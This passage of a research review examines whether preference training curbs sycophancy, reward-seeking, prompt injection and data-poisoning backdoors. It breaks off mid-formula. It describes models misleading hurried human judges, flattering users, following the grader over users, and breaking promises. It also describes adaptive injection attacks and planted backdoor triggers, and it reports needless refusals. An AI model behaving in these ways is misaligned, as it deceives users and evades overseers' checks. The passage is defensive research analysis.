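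People have blind spots too, and a policy can learn to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Judges with more time or better tools would presumably have caught more errors. But labellers and users are usually in a hurry too, and checking an answer properly takes longer as models take on harder work.

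### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of preference training making a product less stable between versions is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year. It finished rolling out another on 25 April, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

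The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it more generally blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

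OpenAI gives no weights for its signals, but invented numbers show how a modest change could have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and user ratings score it 1.5 points above. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer is 0.25 points behind overall. With a weight of 1, it is 0.5 points ahead. For a reference model that gives either answer half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would flatter 8% of the time at the lower weight and more than 99% at the higher one. The same exponential that makes a model's answers consistent also makes its behaviour change sharply when two signals are close to balanced and someone adjusts one of them.

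OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Automatic tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and here the users had done nothing wrong.
- A trial with a small number of users went well, since they seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy as such.

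The user trial is less trustworthy than the others. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval will score well on a test that measures approval. OpenAI relied on the numbers despite the testers' unease and has since said that this was the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems, including unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good.

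The episode partly supports the critics of user feedback. Nobody manipulated the ratings, and OpenAI says they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's main reward signal, which also came from post-training, had been limiting sycophancy. The failure came from the balance between signals and from tests that did not check for sycophancy. OpenAI recovered quickly because it still had the old model and could restore it, which did not depend on RLHF.

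### Behaviour that depends on the grader

A model that has learned to please users is at least responding to people, but training might also teach it to respond to the grader that scores it. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model looks exactly like one that has learned the behaviour itself. However, it would behave well only as long as it expected the grader to reward it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its users. They make two copies of the model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one style of code and users favour another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, which don't mention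 the preferences. Each copy should use the style its documents attribute to the grader more often than the other copy does if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows users. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right one each time on short Python tasks.

They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did when its preferences conflicted with someone else's. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

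In another test, with higher stakes than coding style, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the documents about finishing tasks didn't corrupt an honest model. Changing what the model had learned about its grader was enough to bring the rate down to 9%, which means it kept its promise nearly every time. The same change had far less effect earlier in training, and the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

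Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The grader in the o3 documents checks code automatically, so this is evidence about training on verifiable rewards, not directly about training on human preferences. A reward model is also a grader, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most alert to rewards in conversation, but they tested only coding environments. Finished products also go through safety training, which these checkpoints lacked.

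The effect also does not appear in every model. In December 2026, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using checkpoints from before and after the model's verifiable-reward training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, but the model's training is thoroughly documented, and the code and results are public. Perhaps the effect needs a larger model or much more reinforcement learning.

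Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. One such pressure may be the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough variety it prevails even if it starts out very rare. For example, if 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit rewarded in only one kind is reinforced by about 100 updates, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all 10,000.

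That would be difficult for developers, who usually fix a model that has learned something too narrow by training it on a broader range of tasks. This works when the bad habit scores poorly on the new tasks. A model that correctly infers what each grader rewards will score well on those tasks too, so adding them will not correct the habit.

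## Whether training on preferences resists hostile text in the input

In a prompt injection, somebody tries to change the model's answers, which nobody did in the tests of stability. For example, a model that summarises product reviews reads whatever reviewers write, which may include a sentence that a rival seller has addressed to the model.

The attacker manipulates the model only through the data it reads. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material they apply to as a single sequence of tokens, and much of its training teaches it to follow instructions. The user is honest, unlike the crowdworkers in the early red-teaming studies, who attacked the assistant themselves.

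Preference training could make a model more vulnerable to hostile text if, as Li and colleagues suspected, it teaches the model to comply with the latest request. But a preference pair can also record which of two instructions a model should have followed. A defence called SecAlign uses this idea.

### Pairs made by rule

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe the original method and an improved version. The developer first gives untrusted text a message type of its own, apart from the developer's and the user's messages. Software keeps the text inside that slot, but the model still has to learn to ignore instructions it finds there. The researchers make the training pairs for this as follows:

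1. Take an ordinary example with an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
2. Draw a second example at random and insert its instruction, say a question about the history of yoga, into the first example's data.
3. Label the answer to the first instruction, the recipe, as preferred.
4. Label the answer to the inserted instruction, the one about yoga, as rejected.

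Training then minimises the usual DPO loss on the prompt with the insertion, $x_{\mathrm{inj}}$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the recipe, $y_l$ is the answer about yoga, and the reference model is the undefended model that training starts from.

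A rule picks the preferred answer without any person comparing the two. It depends only on which instruction an answer responds to, so the recipe would be preferred even if it were a bad one. The only human judgement is the decision that the user's instruction outranks anything in the data. SecAlign therefore provides evidence about preference training as a technique, but hardly any about human feedback. The rule may well be better than people for this purpose, because its labels are perfectly consistent, cost almost nothing and involve no labeller whom an attacker could recruit.

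### Lost usefulness

SecAlign's developers originally reported that it blocked nearly all attacks while barely reducing the model's usefulness. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found both claims overstated. The original tests relied mainly on a single injected instruction, and they measured usefulness by comparing answers with those of an old OpenAI model, a test too easy to reveal much. When Jia's team compared answers from the same model with and without SecAlign, an AI judge preferred the SecAlign answers only 36% of the time.

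The team also tested StruQ, an earlier defence that uses SFT where SecAlign uses DPO. They applied both defences to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which allows a fairly direct comparison of imitation and preference training. In the table, usefulness is the average score on ordinary tasks, and the attack columns give the average score on the attacker's task, where lower is better. The first number in each cell comes from seven language tasks and the second from multiple-choice exam questions.

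| Version | Usefulness | Optimised attack | Same attack, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ (SFT) | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign (DPO) | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Preference training resisted attacks better than imitation did, but it reduced usefulness slightly more and still failed often. The attack scores come from only 50 and 25 cases, so the exact values are uncertain.

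The loss was far worse in agents, which use tools such as e-mail and banking software for a user and so read a lot of text from strangers. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the undefended Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of tasks and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues trace the collapse to a shortcut the model learned. SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes last, after a long message from the developer, and the model often gave an empty response.

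Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the insertions at the beginning of the data, and it takes both answers in each pair from the undefended model instead of an old dataset. That model doesn't need to be secure to write the answers, because it sees each instruction separately. The defended model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks with both changes, compared with 15.5% with either change alone.

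That is well above the undefended model's score, but the gain seems specific to Llama 3.3, and the researchers can't fully explain it. On Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the defence lowered the score slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

The defended model followed 4.0% of the injections in one benchmark when it trained on its own answers, but 36.2% when it trained on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model. The researchers think that when a model trains on another model's answers, part of the training goes into copying the other model's style.

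### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same injections against every defence, while in an adaptive test the attacker keeps revising them based on the defended model's responses. Meta-SecAlign looks close to a solution against fixed attacks. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on another agent benchmark, although its training pairs contained no agent tasks.

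In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) tested the same defence against adaptive attacks. Two of them had helped to develop the defence, Meta-SecAlign, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any attempt on a test case works, and the adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts per case.

| Model and tasks | Undefended, fixed | Meta-SecAlign, fixed | Undefended, adaptive | Meta-SecAlign, adaptive |
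|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 98.1% | 1.8% | 100% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, following instructions | 98.9% | 2.9% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 81.3% | 78.8% |

The *SecPO* paper cites success rates above 95% for the strongest published attacks on Meta-SecAlign. In the paper's own adaptive tests, attacks succeeded 78.8% to 95.1% of the time. On AgentDojo, the defence made almost no difference to a persistent attacker.

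Part of the gap between the two kinds of test comes from the number of attempts. The fixed test of instruction following tries six versions of each injection. Suppose every attempt on Llama had an independent 0.3% chance of success. At least one of six attempts would then succeed in 1.8% of cases, and at least one of 800 in 91%, which is close to the measured 1.8% and 89.1%. So a low score on a fixed test may partly reflect how few attempts the test makes.

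Repeated attempts alone can't explain the 95.1% success rate, though. The attacker model, which the researchers had trained against the defended Llama, had only ten attempts per case. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed only about 3% of the time. The attacker had found kinds of text that the training pairs did not cover, which fits the argument that context can revive suppressed behaviour.

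Strong injections can make a test hard even when they are written in advance. On DTaP, a benchmark with such injections and more realistic agent tasks, Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack success rate on Qwen only from 50.8% to 45.9%.

Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two defences that train a model to behave the same with and without an injection, one by training its outputs and the other by training its internal state. Neither uses preferences. In one benchmark on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, fixed injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against internal-state training. Adaptive attackers reversed the order, succeeding 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against internal-state training.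 Robustness to known jailbreaks carries over to new ones just as unevenly. Both methods resisted known jailbreaks well, but output training lost much of its protection against adaptive attackers.

### Instructions that take effect later

The pairs in SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign cover a single exchange, in which the model reads an injection and either obeys it or doesn't. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, September 2026) tested injections that take effect only when something happens later in the conversation. The attacker again controls only a document that the model retrieves. The researchers wrote each of 2,002 injections in an immediate and a delayed form, and counted an attack as successful only if the model used a tool to do what the attacker wanted.

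| | Immediate injections | Delayed injections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 0% | 11.8% |

Meta-SecAlign stopped every immediate injection. Its failures on delayed injections all came at the later turn, when the model was responding to a harmless user message and the hostile text was already in the conversation history. The defence had taught the model to ignore instructions in newly arrived data, but not to keep ignoring them in every later turn.

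To address this case, Szczepaniak and colleagues continued the DPO training on 1,200 pairs in which the preferred answer ignores the planted instruction at the later turn. The success rate fell to 9.6% after 50 updates, then rose to 10.4% after 150. A larger or more varied set of pairs might do better, but most of the failure remained even after training aimed directly at it.

Separate detectors did better than Meta-SecAlign against delayed injections but worse against immediate ones. After training on delayed injections, two small classifiers that screen documents before the model reads them cut the success rate of delayed injections to about 8%. Immediate injections succeeded 12.9% and 8.0% of the time against the two classifiers, compared with 0% against Meta-SecAlign. The two kinds of defence therefore seem worth combining.

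General safety training has a similar gap. xAI's Grok 4.20, which had no SecAlign training, carried out none of 896 immediate injections but 34.2% of the delayed versions.

### The wrong reference model

In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues argue that the DPO loss causes part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness. Like the KL penalty in PPO, the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model, which normally helps preserve the policy's abilities. Here, though, the training prompts contain injections and the reference model is the undefended model, which follows them, so the loss pulls the policy towards following them too.

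The remedy starts from an imaginary ideal model. When the prompt contains an injection, this model answers as if the injection were absent. When there is no injection, it answers exactly as the undefended model does. Together the two requirements give

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

where $x_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the same prompt without the injection. Nobody has the ideal model, but the right-hand side is easy to compute. The researchers inserted the injections themselves, so they still have the clean prompts and can run the undefended model on them. The SecPO loss is the DPO loss with this one substitution:

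$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}\right)$$

For any single pair, both losses push the weights in the same direction but with different strengths. The strength is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the expression inside the large brackets. Suppose an injection shifts the undefended model's log-odds by 50 towards the wrong answer. Shifts of this size are plausible because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The table shows the strength of the push with $\beta = 0.1$, the value the researchers used.

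| Point in training | DPO | SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| After training has undone the shift | 0.007 | 0.5 |

By the second row, DPO has almost stopped learning from this pair. The policy now favours the right answer only as strongly as the undefended model does on a clean prompt, which leaves little margin against a more persuasive injection. SecPO is still strengthening this preference. Its updates are largest on the pairs whose injections swayed the undefended model most, so it is not equivalent to DPO with a higher learning rate.

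In a training run on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell to about −400 with DPO and about −700 with SecPO. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss matches a KL-penalised objective if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they acknowledge that labels fixed by rule may not follow that model.

The second part of the diagnosis is that Meta-SecAlign trains on weak injections. The researchers therefore added adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks designed to defeat it. For every training example, an attacker model made 240 attempts to mislead the current version of the model, and the most successful attempt went into the training pair. None of the attacks in the table below appeared in training.

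| Adaptive attack | Model | Meta-SecAlign | With adversarial training | With SecPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, up to 800 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Trained attacker, 10 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Adversarial training and the change of reference model both helped. The change of reference model mattered most for Qwen under the 800-attempt search, where the attacker still succeeded in most cases against adversarial training alone. On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against the full method, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. On DTaP, the rates were 7.6% and 45.9%.

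The method needed a moderate amount of computation. Adversarial training of Llama took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The researchers then reused the stored injections to train the larger Qwen model in seven hours on eight processors, so Qwen's adversarial training was not tailored to it. Usefulness barely changed, with Qwen's average on six general tests going from 88.9% to 89.1% and its AgentDojo score from 89.7% to 90.7%.

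The injections that still worked tended to present the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the model also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result might not notice the attack. The average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which would deter casual attackers but not those seeking to steal money.

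The researchers also assumed that the system can always identify untrusted text, and they switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning in both training and testing. Training on single exchanges may also leave the method vulnerable to delayed injections.

### What the laboratories report

Laboratories now publish prompt-injection results for their own models, though their tests measure different things. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Injections hidden in content that an agent processes succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another model in the family. These figures are shares of attempts in test environments, so they don't give the chance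 of a breach in real use.

The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained by self-play with rewards for finding successful attacks. Reinforcement learning therefore helps at least to find weaknesses. Chen and colleagues list GPT-Red among the laboratories' proprietary adversarial-training methods, which suggests a process similar to SecPO's. If OpenAI's models were trained against GPT-Red before being tested with it, the 0.05% partly measures resistance to an attacker they had already faced.

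Anthropic's figures help separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the protections around it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in browser agent tests from May 2026, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 without additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. Without safeguards, the rate was 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Better models and added safeguards both helped, but most of the protection for Opus 4.8 came from the safeguards.

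Safeguards had protected Opus 4.6 much less a few months earlier. According to VentureBeat, a single attack in a test with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the setting and the number of attempts.

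Anthropic's later models resisted attacks better in coding tests. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Claude Fable 5's system card (the safety report published with the model), gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

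These figures compare either different models, which vary in size, data and every stage of training, or the same model with and without safeguards, so none of them isolates the effect of preference training.

Results from outside tests are more mixed. Using the same 800-attempt search on AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues succeeded in 11.3% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own much smaller model's 8.8% is about level with GPT-5.5's result, since the difference is only two of the test's 80 cases. They also collected published results for six defences, including filters and detectors, that developers can add around Gemini 2.5 Pro without retraining it. Adaptive attacks still succeeded between 83% and 99% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards evidently did far better in Anthropic's own tests, but the attacks were different, so the figures don't show which filters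 are stronger.

Commercial models may resist hostile text partly by refusing too much. On a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to harmless data, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the undefended Qwen3.6-27B. They read the transcripts and found that needless refusals explained much of Opus 5's shortfall.

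## Whether it removes poison planted earlier in training

RLHF comes after pretraining and SFT, so it could in principle overwrite whatever an attacker planted in either. If it does, the surveys are right to list it as a defence against data poisoning.

In some experiments, training on clean feedback cut a backdoor's success rate from over 90% to almost zero, but in others it left the backdoor about as strong as before.

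### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of pretraining poison depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset. Researchers used to measure the share, which made large models look safer because they train on more data, so an attacker would have to supply more text to reach the same share. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its trigger appeared.

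At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

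Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether that backdoor survives safety training, so their result does not show that 250 documents can compromise a finished chatbot. They did test a different backdoor, which switched the model's language, by continuing pretraining on clean text. It weakened slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

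The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated whether comments that strangers post on web pages would end up in training data. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 72% of the simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to select training data. An attacker who picks a page at random therefore has about a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the dataset. Placing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

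### Backdoors that disappeared

Sanderson and colleagues report the clearest case of removal. Their poisoned models obeyed harmful requests over 90% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. After further training with either DPO or PPO on clean harmlessness preference pairs from Bai and colleagues' collection, that rate fell to near zero in every model they tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

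Most of the DPO runs started from models trained on only about 22 poisoned examples. In the smallest model, clean DPO also reduced the attack's success rate to 0% with as many as 180. The researchers then scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, to check whether the trigger still made answers worse without producing outright compliance. The scores with and without the trigger matched.

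Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, report a case where poison seemed to be removed, but the result is harder to interpret. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied SFT and DPO with clean data on helpfulness and safety. In one version, the poisoned text showed an assistant obeying harmful requests that contained a trigger. After post-training, the researchers found no consistent sign that the trigger made these models less safe than clean ones.

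The trigger still often made the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full training run, were too weak to learn something as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request. The researchers also had no success rate from before post-training to compare against, because a base model does not yet hold conversations. So safety training may have removed this backdoor, or the models may never have properly learned it.

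### Backdoors that survived

The same study planted three other kinds of poison, also at 0.1%, and all of them survived SFT and DPO:

- One trigger made the model write gibberish, and in the finished models it still did so on up to 100% of prompts. This attack also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%.
- Another made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. In models above 1 billion parameters, it extracted more text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models.
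- The third had no trigger. Its documents favoured one product over a rival or stated a false comparison as fact, and the finished models leaned towards the attacker's choice whoever asked.

The best-known example of a backdoor surviving RLHF comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to put vulnerabilities into code when a trigger was present. The backdoor stayed active through PPO with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the vulnerabilities became slightly more frequent in one configuration of that experiment. Hubinger's team considered noise and improved ability as possible explanations for the increase.

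Classic RLHF failed this direct test, but the attack was unusually strong. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed a weaker attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent that issues shell commands, using SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training on clean data. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Its trigger was either a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, or a type of file path that a user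 might mention in an ordinary request.

| 4-billion-parameter agent | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, any of 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, any of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

In the figures around 92%, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. A single attempt works about half the time, which is still serious for an agent that runs what it writes. The later stages barely changed either figure.

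Clean SFT made this backdoor appear more often. Before SFT, the 32-attempt rate for the file path averaged 30% and varied widely between training runs, because the base model had not learned the chat format. Without the trigger, the finished agents almost never wrote the command, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests.

However, the attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. Its 0.1% rate amounts to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the finished agent wrote the command within 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts.

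In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the attacker supplies the whole model, a coding model that sends the attacker a file of credentials when a trigger appears in text it reads. The developer, who doesn't know this, trains it on clean programming tasks, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning that rewards solving the task.

| Model | As supplied | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
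|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all the reduction in backdoor behavior came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to one case at most. But when the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and they couldn't explain why. The reward in this stage didn't use human preferences, so the result applies more to reinforcement learning in general than to RLHF. Planting the backdoor also lowered the largest model's score on a standard programming benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, which would probably have made a developer who knew the original score suspicious.

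Other studies of agents also found that the final stage of training left backdoors in place. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes backdoors that make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success, and Zhan and colleagues note that rewards for completing tasks left the attacks in that study essentially unaffected. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in coding agents that made them worse at ordinary tasks. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning restored their performance, which removed a warning sign of the backdoor, but left the attack's success essentially unchanged.

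### Larger models

These studies disagree about whether poison is more likely to persist in larger models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the final 32-attempt rate for the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the larger ones. Hubinger's team also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models. Zhan and colleagues found no clear trend with model size.

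Graf and colleagues found the opposite in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which they pretrained on data that included text favouring one brand over a rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the base models' preference for the favoured brand rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

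The study included no preference training, so it can't show whether RLHF would have removed the rest. A mild preference for a brand may also fade for different reasons than a fixed command does. The models in both pretraining studies are tiny by commercial standards, and the trends run in opposite directions, so the results can't be safely extrapolated to a frontier model.

### Feedback corrects what its data exercises

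Most of these results would make sense if feedback corrected only the behaviour that its data elicits. None of the studies states this explanation in full. It is an inference from their results and from how reinforcement learning updates a model.

Methods such as PPO estimate the direction in which to change the weights from the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

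The advantage $A(x,y)$ is an answer's score, including the KL penalty, minus the policy's average score on that prompt. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make the answer more probable. An answer that scores below that average has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less probable.

The ideal policy under the KL penalty would produce every low-scoring answer less often, but actual training adjusts the model using only the answers it samples.

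Suppose the planted behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the sampled answers and costs $\Delta$ points of reward when it does. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the behaviour, so that $p = \sigma(z)$. The average reward then contains the term $-\Delta p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = -\Delta\, p\,(1-p)$$

For a behaviour that appears in half of the answers, the slope is $-0.25\Delta$. For one that appears once in 100,000 answers, it is about $-0.00001\Delta$, which is 25,000 times weaker. If a run samples one answer to each of 31,000 prompts, the number Ouyang and colleagues used for PPO, the rarer behaviour has only about a 27% chance of appearing even once, so usually it would not be penalised at all.

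A backdoor can work every time the attacker uses it and still rarely show up in training. If one training prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the model always responds to it, the behaviour appears in one answer in 100,000. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose an even rarer trigger.

DPO avoids the sampling problem because it learns from answers already in the preference pairs. It can make an answer less likely even if the policy would hardly ever write it, but only if someone has included that answer, or one like it, in a pair.

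Clean feedback can remove a backdoor even if it doesn't contain the attacker's trigger, which it normally doesn't. It did so in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, where the researchers added the trigger only to poisoned pairs, so the models presumably never saw it during clean preference training. The models most likely learned to refuse harmful requests more firmly and carried this over to prompts with the trigger. If so, feedback would need to cover the behaviour that the backdoor produces, but wouldn't need to include the trigger.

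Zhan and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain when a correction carries over. It describes how one clean update, in their case during SFT, changes a backdoor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\; G_{\mathrm{bd}} \cdot G_{\mathrm{cl}}$$

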